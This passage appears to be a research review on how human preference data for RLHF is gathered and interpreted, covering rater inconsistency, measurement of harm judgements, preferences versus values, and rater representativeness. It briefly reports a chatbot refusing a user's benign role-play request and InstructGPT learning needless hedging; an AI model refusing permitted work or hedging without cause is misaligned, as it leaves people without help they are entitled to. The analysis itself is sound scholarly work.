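Repeating and rewording questions can expose non-attitudes and constructed preferences, but neither check would catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the task. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical enough to act on.

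Suppose a rater always reads "helpful" as "informative". She picks A for the user with the dying mother because it gives more reasons and clearer advice. She picks it again a month later, when the answers are swapped, and when the user's message is reworded, and she picks the more informative answer on other prompts too. She passes every check because the checks only compare her answers with one another, and she read "helpful" the same way each time. She believed the company was asking about information and may privately think B would be better for the family, but the developer records her choice as a preference for frankness with the dying.

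Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for every group that answers it. Without invariance, an average mixes answers to different questions. If two groups of raters value different things, a developer might build a chatbot that adapts to each, but if they only understand "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. To tell these cases apart, researchers can test whether people from different groups answer an item differently even when they are alike in the quality it measures, or they can interview raters about how they read the instructions. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so differences in their answers could reflect different values or different readings of the words.

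Agreement between raters also does not settle whether their answers express preferences they hold. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a UCLA project that sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The researchers focused on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded, but the coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

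Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract words such as "helpful" with concrete criteria and examples. But Kraus and Kroll warn that on subjective questions, rigid definitions can stop people from using the ordinary understanding the researcher wanted to study. If a company defined "helpful" so precisely that every rater picked B for the dying mother, it would have measured how well raters apply its definition.

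Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, found that the teams who collect such judgements rarely check more than whether annotators agree. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most interviewees calculated agreement and tried to raise it, and several said they knew that agreement did not show the labels were correct. One had worked on a team that marked gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team switched from single sentences to longer passages because coders agreed more often on them. It then counted a remark once even if a lawyer had made it five times, although repetition affects how jurors hear it.

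Teams seldom ask the same rater the same question twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. One interviewee said of the practice, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

The same paper distinguishes between causes of bad labels that look alike in the data. Raters who split over the dying mother might do so because some were careless, because the instructions do not rank candour against comfort, because the prompt leaves out what the mother would want, or because the raters' values differ. The label may also come from the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model used in place of a person. Retraining careless raters would not fix a prompt that lacks the necessary facts. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend retests and letting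 annotators say that they cannot judge an item.

Some interviewees considered labels valid if the labels could be used to train an accurate model, but this is a poor test for reward models. If all raters read "helpful" as "informative", a reward model could predict their choices very well even though the labels recorded which answers raters found informative rather than helpful.

### How often raters contradict themselves

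To see how common these problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores rather than comparisons, and the PluriHarms scores are for users' requests rather than chatbots' answers. The researchers chose these datasets because people rarely judge the same thing twice in the better-known RLHF datasets.

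A person's scores for two very similar items counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because an appendix reports 55% for about 44,000 pairs.

Forty-four cases in PRISM are more telling. In each, one person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to a reply that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

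The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as faults of the instrument, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. They judged this partly by subject. They reasoned that a greeting gives people no plausible basis for a preference, so wildly different scores for one suggest that the rater had none. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving pleasantries and seven of the eight involving factual questions, but none on matters of opinion or value.

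This is good evidence that people score trivial exchanges more or less arbitrarily. It is much weaker evidence about questions like the dying mother's, since only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. It also doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis left out everyone who gave the same item similar scores.

PluriHarms looks for framing effects in three pairs of prompts that it treats as asking for the same thing in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave one version 100 and the other 0, and the average across raters fell from about 80 to 65. A shift in the average is more serious for a developer than one rater's inconsistency, because recruiting more raters would not remove it. However, a single researcher decided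 which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

Carelessness could explain some of these results, including the scores for the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and subject of the prompt. Carelessness is therefore an incomplete explanation, but these findings do not show how much of the remaining inconsistency arises because raters have no preference to express.

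### What the inconsistency ratio measures

The paper's most widely applicable claim is that inconsistency pushes safety judgements in one direction. To test it, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure for people who had not scored the same prompt twice. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater *a* and theme *t* with at least five scored prompts, they calculated:

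inconsistency ratio(*a*, *t*) = Var(*a*, *t*) / E[Var_random(*a*, *t*)]

The ratio divides Var(*a*, *t*), the variance, or spread, of the rater's scores within the theme, by the average variance in random sets of the same size drawn from all of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on one theme more alike than prompts in general, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and one well above 1 as a sign of instability. Raters' average ratios were mostly below 1.

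They then divided the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Because the less consistent raters were more permissive, a developer who weighted everyone equally would get a more lenient standard of harm.

To measure the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They did this with all raters and with each half separately. The paper reports that filtering out the high-inconsistency raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

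The paper's own details support smaller effects. According to its appendix, using only the consistent half of the raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. Together, these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but neither filter alone changed that many. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. Any random half of the raters would also reverse some labels, particularly because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

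A larger doubt is that the ratio can make a rater look unstable when she has only noticed that some requests are worse than others. Imagine five prompts about privacy that range from how schools store grades to how to find a stranger's home address. One rater scores them 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, a variance of 50. Another scores them 5, 30, 50, 75 and 95, a variance of 1,014. If random sets of five have an average variance of 800 for both people, their ratios are about 0.06 and 1.27, which makes the second rater look unstable.

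The prompts in PluriHarms differ in severity by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150 prompts that covered the whole range but came mostly from the middle. People's scores rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59). If every theme had the same mix of mild and severe prompts, a rater who judged only by severity would have a ratio of about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

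This reading could also explain the direction of the bias. A rater who considers a whole topic off limits will give uniformly high scores and have a low ratio. A rater who separates innocent questions from dangerous ones will have a higher ratio and a lower average. The scale's upper limit may also contribute, since someone who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary.

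The ratio also seems to depend heavily on the prompts. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance in the ratio as differences between raters (0.036 against 0.008). Raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variance. Li and colleagues found that features of a prompt, such as the kind of harm involved, explained about 27% of the variation in harm scores, so raters were responding to what they read.

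The ratio therefore does not distinguish a lack of preferences from sensitivity to real differences, so filtering by it might remove a developer's most discerning raters. The 44 PRISM cases are better evidence than the larger PluriHarms analysis because they use repeated scores for identical prompts, which avoids this problem.

### Raters under strain

A preference might also depend on the rater's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes what raters reward. After hours of reading about abuse and suicide, a rater who might have preferred answer A on another day might favour answer B because its opening sympathy is a relief to read.

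They model the effect with a simple sum. If a fraction *f* of comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing the more comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by *f*δ. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fitted this split exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning could then enlarge the effect. If training reached its theoretical optimum with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the odds of the comforting answer would be about 3.3 times higher than without the bias.

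Adding raters would not help if they all worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, their data would be about as informative as data from 48 independent people.

All of these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced violent material, high quotas and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who rank chatbot answers, or of its effect on any model. Safety labellers may later do preference work for the same vendor, or the preference work may itself include distressing conversations, but public sources do not show how often either happens.

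The paper proposes an audit to test whether raters' answers express preferences they hold. Its most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditionally validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this. Outsiders could test whether models offer quicker and stronger validation on prompts about distress than on neutral ones. But a company might have trained its model to be warm on purpose, so a positive result would not show that tired or distressed raters caused it. For now, the idea gives developers a reason to record raters' working hours and recent exposure to distressing material alongside each comparison.

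### When an uncertain choice is still useful

Defenders of ordinary practice can point out that many comparisons are easy, such as when one answer is correct and the other contains an invented fact, or when one doesn't address the question. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that raters probably have stable preferences in such cases. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also suggests this, because people were more consistent about answers they had called much better. The study then trained and tested its model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

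The close comparisons still matter. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after reversing some of the choices. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the largest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Real wavering would be less harmful because it would reverse only some of the close choices, but the result suggests that a developer cannot count on easy comparisons to make up for errors in difficult ones. The dying mother's case is difficult because both answers are competent.

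Pooling many people's answers removes some errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people like advertisements to appear in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared them. The halves matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. A group's result can be stable even when individuals are erratic, as long as their errors cancel out. But a wording that nudges everyone the same way would shift both halves alike and leave the reliability just as high.

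Inconsistent choices can also be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of the contexts where she sees them has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1.

They object that the percentage alone does not explain why a rater wavers. She might lean towards A but sometimes give more weight to the mother's fear. Or she might pick whichever answer appears on the left, where the developer put A 75% of the time. The first pattern is some evidence of how she weighs candour against comfort, but the second reflects only how the developer arranged the screen, and a reward model should not learn from it.

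Basic checks are cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the judgements in a 10,000-judgement task, at 50 cents each, adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Varying the order and wording takes more effort, and interviews with 10 to 20 raters could show how they understand the instructions. No one yet knows whether filtering or reweighting answers based on such checks would produce a better reward model.

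## Whether preferences can stand in for values

If a rater picks answer B for the user with the dying mother, and would pick it again next month with the order of the answers swapped and the message reworded, her choice reflects a preference she holds. But the developer still doesn't know what she values.

Inferring a value from a choice takes two steps. The first, from the choice to a preference, fails if the rater was guessing or misread the task. The second, from the preference to what the rater considers worth pursuing or respecting, can fail even when the preference is firm. One rater might prefer B because she thinks people have a right to decide how much they hear about their own death. Another might prefer it because he thinks relatives should shield the dying from bad news, and B seems less likely than A to end in a blunt conversation. If they were also shown an answer D, which advises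 the user to keep the prognosis from her mother altogether, the first rater would reject it and the second might like it best. The developer could not have predicted this disagreement from their choices of B over A.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call approaches "preferentist" if they treat preferences as basic, without explaining or justifying them by anything more fundamental. They count RLHF among these approaches because it represents what people want as a single score and trains a model to maximise it. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a developer who wants to predict what people would endorse in a new situation has to understand those values and reasons.

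### What a ranking leaves out

"She prefers B" can mean that she tends to choose B, that she likes it more, or that she judges it better after weighing everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the mathematics fits all of these meanings, since it needs only an ordering of two options. They therefore call preference a "thin" concept.

Philosophers call words such as "good" and "bad" thin because they evaluate something while hardly describing it. "Cruel" and "honest" are thick because, as Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, they pick out features of the world and evaluate them at the same time. A rater who calls answer A cruel, rather than just worse, tells the developer what kind of fault to look for.

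Anthropologists use "thick description" in a related sense, to mean an account of what people do that includes the setting and what their actions mean to them. The table gives increasingly thick descriptions of one rater's hypothetical judgement.

| Description of the judgement | What a developer could infer |
|---|---|
| She prefers B to A | B should score higher than A |
| She thinks B is kinder | Kindness matters to her, at least in this case |
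| She thinks B is kinder because it lets the mother decide how much to hear | She would probably reject D, however gently it was worded |
| She once heard her father's prognosis from a doctor before he did, and felt she had taken something that belonged to him. Her family's custom is to ask the sick person first | She cares who hears the news first as well as how they hear it, and she may not expect other families to share the custom |

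Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan is an author of both papers). A ranking cannot show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because she wants to be there for her children. It also cannot separate values from other influences, since a person who puts career ahead of relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. When groups disagree, rankings make a dispute about reasons look like a difference in taste. If raters split 60 to 40 over the dying mother, a developer can average their choices but has no arguments to examine.

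The same paper observes that a developer needs some idea of people's values before collecting any comparisons. The number of possible pairs is unlimited, so someone has to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether people value integrity, for example, a researcher has to know to ask about cases where truth conflicts with kindness.

OpenAI's InstructGPT may be an example of a value losing its content in training. The company told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. When the researchers asked the trained model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that raters tended to reward answers that hedge and that the reward model picked this up.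 Humility is a virtue where there is real doubt, and the model seems to have learned to hedge without that condition. But the researchers also believed that better-chosen training data could greatly reduce the problem, so this is weak evidence that comparisons must always lose such conditions.

### Values without a common scale

A reward model gives every answer a number, so it always ranks one of two answers higher or scores them equally, but people sometimes can't do either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. This person might prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

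Slightly improving one of two responses, A and B, can show whether a rater considers them tied or has a preferential gap between them. If she thinks they are exactly equal, correcting a clumsy sentence in A should make her prefer A. If she can't rank them because candour and comfort seem to her different kinds of good, she still won't be able to rank them after the correction. A reward model can represent her inability to rank them only by giving A and B equal scores, and it would then predict that she will choose the improved A more often than not.

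Some invented numbers show what a single score requires. Suppose the rater would give A 8 for candour and 4 for comfort, and B 5 for candour and 9 for comfort. To combine them, she needs a weight *w* for candour, leaving 1 − *w* for comfort:

score of A = 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*

score of B = 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.625. If the rater picks B, a developer who knew all four marks could infer only that *w* was below 0.625 on this occasion. An ordinary comparison doesn't record the marks, and a rater who has no settled weight must still pick an answer.

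Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling three steps separately: a person evaluates the options against each value, combines the results as far as she is willing to, and then decides. Such a model could give each answer several scores, or a range of scores, and leave some pairs of answers unranked. There is some evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. Li cites a 2019 study of two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

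A single score can sometimes handle conflicting values, however. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because many of the harmlessness prompts asked for help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. Yet a reward model trained on both sets learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, since the prompt usually made it clear which value should take priority.

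For harder choices, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. Raters who can't rank candour against comfort might still agree that such a reply is best, and a single score could represent their agreement. The lack of a common scale is therefore a bigger problem when every available answer takes a side.

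### Preferences that deserve no weight

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how to act on a set of preferences but not whether they are worth satisfying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A woman whose relatives have always made her medical decisions might sincerely prefer that they hear her prognosis first. If she worked as a rater, her choices could be consistent and still reflect a lack of freedom.

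Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences of this kind. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. Others "launder" preferences by correcting for bias, or ask what people would want if they were better informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such repair depends on a judgement from outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice. They are right, though some repairs need much less outside judgement than others. Correcting a rater's mistake about what a medicine does is fairly uncontroversial, but deciding that a woman's deference to her family is oppression, when she may have thought about it and endorsed it, requires a view about how people should live.

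*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, and warns that preferences recorded at one moment can misrepresent the commitments. The daughter might want reassurance tonight but wish a year from now that she had spoken to her mother sooner. A developer has to decide which of these preferences the chatbot should serve. The paper adds that the aim of satisfying expressed preferences does not by itself distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

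People can also hold different preferences about the same thing, depending on what they have in mind. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted short stories. Their answer is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't show whether they think a company should offer such a chatbot, all things considered.

Developers already override some preferences. For example, OpenAI ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in its final evaluations. That may well be a good rule, but the company did not derive it from people's comparisons of outputs.

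### How alignment papers describe values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, investigated how often researchers use preferences in place of values. They started with four highly cited papers, including the two from 2022 that described InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. They then found 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four. They sorted the 576 by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

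| Question | Result | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75.1% |
| Does it treat values as preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 88.8% |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% |
| Does it treat values as static or changing? | 53% static | 51.0% |

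The criticism that these papers don't define values is fair, because the team kept only papers that treated values as a central concern. A paper about making training more stable would not need an account of values.

The figure of 3% is much less reliable, because the annotators gave different answers to the thin-or-thick question almost half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.07. The annotators later resolved some of their disagreements through discussion, but not all. The figure also depends on a demanding definition. Smart and colleagues counted an account as thick only if it was descriptive and "situated in a societal context", so a paper could use a thick word such as "honest" throughout and still count as thin. Thick accounts were probably rare in these papers, but the share may not be exactly 3%.

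The annotators agreed more closely on whether papers relied on preferences or principles, but the way the team found the papers makes a high figure for preferences likely. All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences, and papers that cite them will often use the same method. A search that started from work on law or machine ethics might have found more papers that relied on principles. The annotators also had to choose between preferences and principles or mark the question as not applicable, though a paper on AI feedback can involve both when a model ranks answers under written principles. The 82% is therefore best read as describing research on RLHF and closely related methods up to 2024. It doesn't show whether the wider use of written principles and rubrics since then has changed the pattern.

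### What people ask for in their own words

Researchers can also ask people to write down what they want. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 people in 75 countries were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should and should not behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed their answers. One researcher coded every answer against a list of values adapted from an existing framework, noting whether the person wanted the value, opposed it or had mixed feelings.

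Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who wanted truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained themselves meant different things. Some wanted sourced claims that reflected expert consensus. Others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted knowledge that was unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress.

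People who want a truthful chatbot would probably all reject an answer that got a date wrong. On a politically disputed question, they could choose opposite answers and each believe they had chosen the truthful one. Wanting a chatbot to be truthful also doesn't show whether someone thinks a daughter should be frank with her dying mother.

Respondents disagreed on some subjects. About 15% mentioned how human-like an AI should be, and of these 57% wanted it to seem human while 33% did not. About 11% mentioned safety restrictions, and of these 65% were in favour and 23% against. One critic of the restrictions described a chatbot refusing to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. If asked to compare two replies, this person could have picked one that helped over one that refused, but the developer would not have learned from that choice why the refusal mattered to them.

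Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also report that people often distinguished between how an AI should behave by default and what it should do on request. One respondent wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". They don't report how many people made this distinction, and the survey question had invited people to describe how behaviour should vary between contexts, so it is unclear how many would have made it unprompted.

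The paper's claim that comparisons cannot capture such distinctions is too strong. A reward model takes in the prompt as well as the answer, so it can learn that an abusive reply is bad after an ordinary question and acceptable when a user has asked for one in a story, if it sees enough examples of both. But it has to infer the rule from those examples and could infer the wrong one, as InstructGPT may have done with humility.

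To compare people's wishes with their behaviour, the researchers also examined 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations. They found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but it illustrates how someone can sincerely want the truth and still choose a less accurate response. The preference may be real, and even stable, but the person hasn't noticed the error.

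The written answers also have limits. Two people who coded the same tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Respondents wrote about 40 words on average and took a median of 13 minutes over the whole survey, so their answers mostly show what came to mind first. They may have left out things that chatbots already do well. Many of the answers are also thin because the question was about how an AI should behave, not why.

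### When a proxy may serve

The researchers who built the early systems made fairly modest claims. Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructions, the people who gave them and the pay all influenced their raters' preferences. They say they do not claim that raters, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. Bai and colleagues say they wanted to test their training techniques and did not set out to define "helpful" and "harmless".

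*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found that most developers do not claim their objectives represent human values. The two exceptions it names are Anthropic, whose 2023 constitution drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights as a source of human values, and Alibaba's Qwen team, which wrote that its training ensures "harmony with human values". Researchers can also use the word "values" loosely. One heading in the paper by Bai and colleagues begins "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits", although the training relied on workers' own interpretations of "helpful" and "harmless".

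These disclaimers answer the charge of overclaiming, but they don't show that comparisons reveal anything about values. A better argument for comparisons is that people can use a thick concept without being able to explain it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for complex intuitions that are easy to express in a judgement but hard to turn into formal rules. An experienced hospice nurse might see at once that answer A would go badly, but struggle to say why. Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" for themselves, so they could use this kind of knowledge, which a strict definition might have excluded.

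Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that preferences carry information about values and can serve as proxies for them, because people form preferences from their values. But they object to making preferences the target. They also argue that raters usually judge an answer by the standards for that kind of answer, such as how well it follows instructions. If so, RLHF teaches a chatbot the standards of a role, and researchers who describe it as matching human preferences have misdescribed their own method.

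This interpretation makes RLHF easier to defend as a training method but harder to defend as a way of eliciting values. A rater who would tell her own mother immediately could still prefer B because she thinks a chatbot should leave the decision to the family. Her choice would be useful evidence about how an assistant should behave, but misleading evidence about what she thinks people owe the dying.

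How well the proxy works also depends on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single score reasonable in narrow contexts without sharp moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework. People generally know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. But the scores are unlikely to stay accurate outside the context in which people gave their judgements, and the same user might ask a general-purpose chatbot about groceries and about a dying mother on the same day. Reinforcement learning adds to the risk because it also maximises any part of the score that doesn't match what people value.

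Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models of value, their proposed replacement for preferences, are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also criticise stating values in plain text, such as a written constitution, because vague principles can fail in new situations and need constant patching. A developer might therefore reasonably keep using comparisons while checking where they go wrong. The developer can check factual claims by looking them up, which is how Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people had picked the answers with the most errors. For the question about the dying mother, the developer would have to ask raters, patients or families what they thought was at stake.

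## Whom the raters represent

A developer has to choose whom to ask before it can learn what people think is at stake when a daughter must decide whether to tell her mother she is dying. Researchers often say that raters should be "representative", but the word has several meanings, and a group can be representative in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of "representative"

In statistics, a representative sample is usually one that resembles the population it comes from. Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed such samples in 1895 as an "approximate miniature" of a country. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous because they did not believe calculation could replace observation. No sample can match its population on every trait. Researchers can only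 match the traits they know about, and a sample with the right shares of women and of people over 70 may still have too few women over 70.

A sample can also be representative because it covers the views that matter. For the question about the dying mother, a developer might want to hear from hospice nurses, recently bereaved people, and families that keep bad news from the sick. Each group may be a tiny part of the population, so a sample that covers them all well will include a larger share of them than the population does.

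In politics, a representative is someone with the authority to act for others. A member of parliament can speak for her voters even if she is older and richer than most of them, while a stranger who shares a voter's age, sex and income has no right to speak for that voter.

OpenAI chose the contractors who trained InstructGPT mainly for how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers, so the contractors were not representative in any of these senses.

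### How a perfect sample can lose a minority

Suppose a fifth of a country's people belong to a religious minority, and 90% of that minority prefer a gentle answer, B, to a frank one, A. Among everyone else, 70% prefer A. A developer recruits 100 raters who match the country exactly, 20 from the minority and 80 from the majority. A gets 56 votes from the majority and 2 from the minority, so it wins 58 to 42.

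Training can turn this narrow win into a near-total one. The fitted score gap is 0.32 in A's favour. If the chatbot starts out giving each answer half the time, and training reaches its theoretical optimum with a penalty weight β of 0.1, it will end up giving A about 96% of the time. Most of the minority will rarely see the answer they prefer, even though the developer recruited the right number of them.

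| Raters | Pick A | Pick B | Gap in A's favour | How often the trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the majority | 70 | 30 | 0.85 | Over 99% |
| 80 from the majority, 20 from the minority | 58 | 42 | 0.32 | About 96% |
| 50 from each | 40 | 60 | −0.41 | About 2% |

If the developer recruits equal numbers from both groups, B wins even though 58% of the country prefers A. As long as both groups type the same prompt and share one set of scores, changing the mix of raters only changes which group's preference loses.

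### From convenient raters to broader samples

For years, researchers mostly relied on whoever was easy to reach for feedback. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, including 22 from 2014 to 2019 that trained older kinds of language system. Few of these 22 used direct human feedback. Many used stand-ins for human judgement, such as the length of a reply or its similarity to a translated TED talk, and none claimed to teach human values.

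The review also covers 50 papers that used feedback to train large language models. Almost all hired crowdworkers, and at least 13 relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing example prompts or evaluating the results. Others used data from sites such as Reddit, whose users became raters without knowing it. The choice of raters would hardly matter if preferences were universal, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the field often assumed they were universal, stable and objective.

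Three later projects recruited more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked scores for chatbot replies to detailed profiles of the people who gave them. Researchers at Meta built Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings in the US and Germany and trained models on them.

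| | PRISM | Community Alignment | US–German study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 1,095 in the US and Germany |
| Recruitment | Prolific, a website for finding study participants; £9 an hour | A data-labelling vendor; $28 to $90 an hour | Prolific |
| Data | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English | 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers |
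| Task | Score up to four replies from "terrible" to "perfect" | Pick the best of four replies | Rate an answer on five qualities, each on a five-point scale |
| Instructions | No definition of a good reply | Give your own opinion | A definition of each quality |
| Main finding in the same paper | Which model wins depends on who chooses | People's preferences vary much more than models' answers | Both the choice of raters and the way of combining ratings change the trained model |

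PRISM includes samples from the UK and the US that the researchers matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set quotas for 33 countries so that the most active workforces would not dominate the sample. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The sample was far broader than a pool of a few dozen contractors, but it included only English speakers and still over-represented white, Western and educated people.

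Raters are usually asked to apply a company's standard, but Community Alignment instructed them, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." The researchers wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but they missed these targets. In India, 69% of the raters were men, and in the US, only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, even those who judged replies in Hindi or Portuguese.

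Zhang and colleagues then ran a second round of recruitment and selected a group of 2,215 people that roughly matches their countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity. They warn against treating even this group as fully representative, because it does not match on education.

The dataset has another gap, which affects questions like the dying mother's. To compare people's views, the researchers had at least ten raters judge the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts. But they instructed the model that drafted these shared prompts to avoid subjects such as health and politics. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but then no one else judged the same replies.

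### When the answers are too alike

A broad group of raters is little help if the answers they are shown are all similar. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, raters cannot show that they disagree about this.

The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and sorted the models' answers using two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. Between 60% and 80% of sets of four answers contained none on the traditional side, or none on the security side. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15%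 to 60%.

More varied answers also made it easier to train a model on traditional preferences. After training with ordinary answers, Meta's Llama model was judged more traditional than the original 50% of the time, no better than chance. With the more varied answers, this rose to 82%. Another language model chose among the answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of answers, but it doesn't show what people want.

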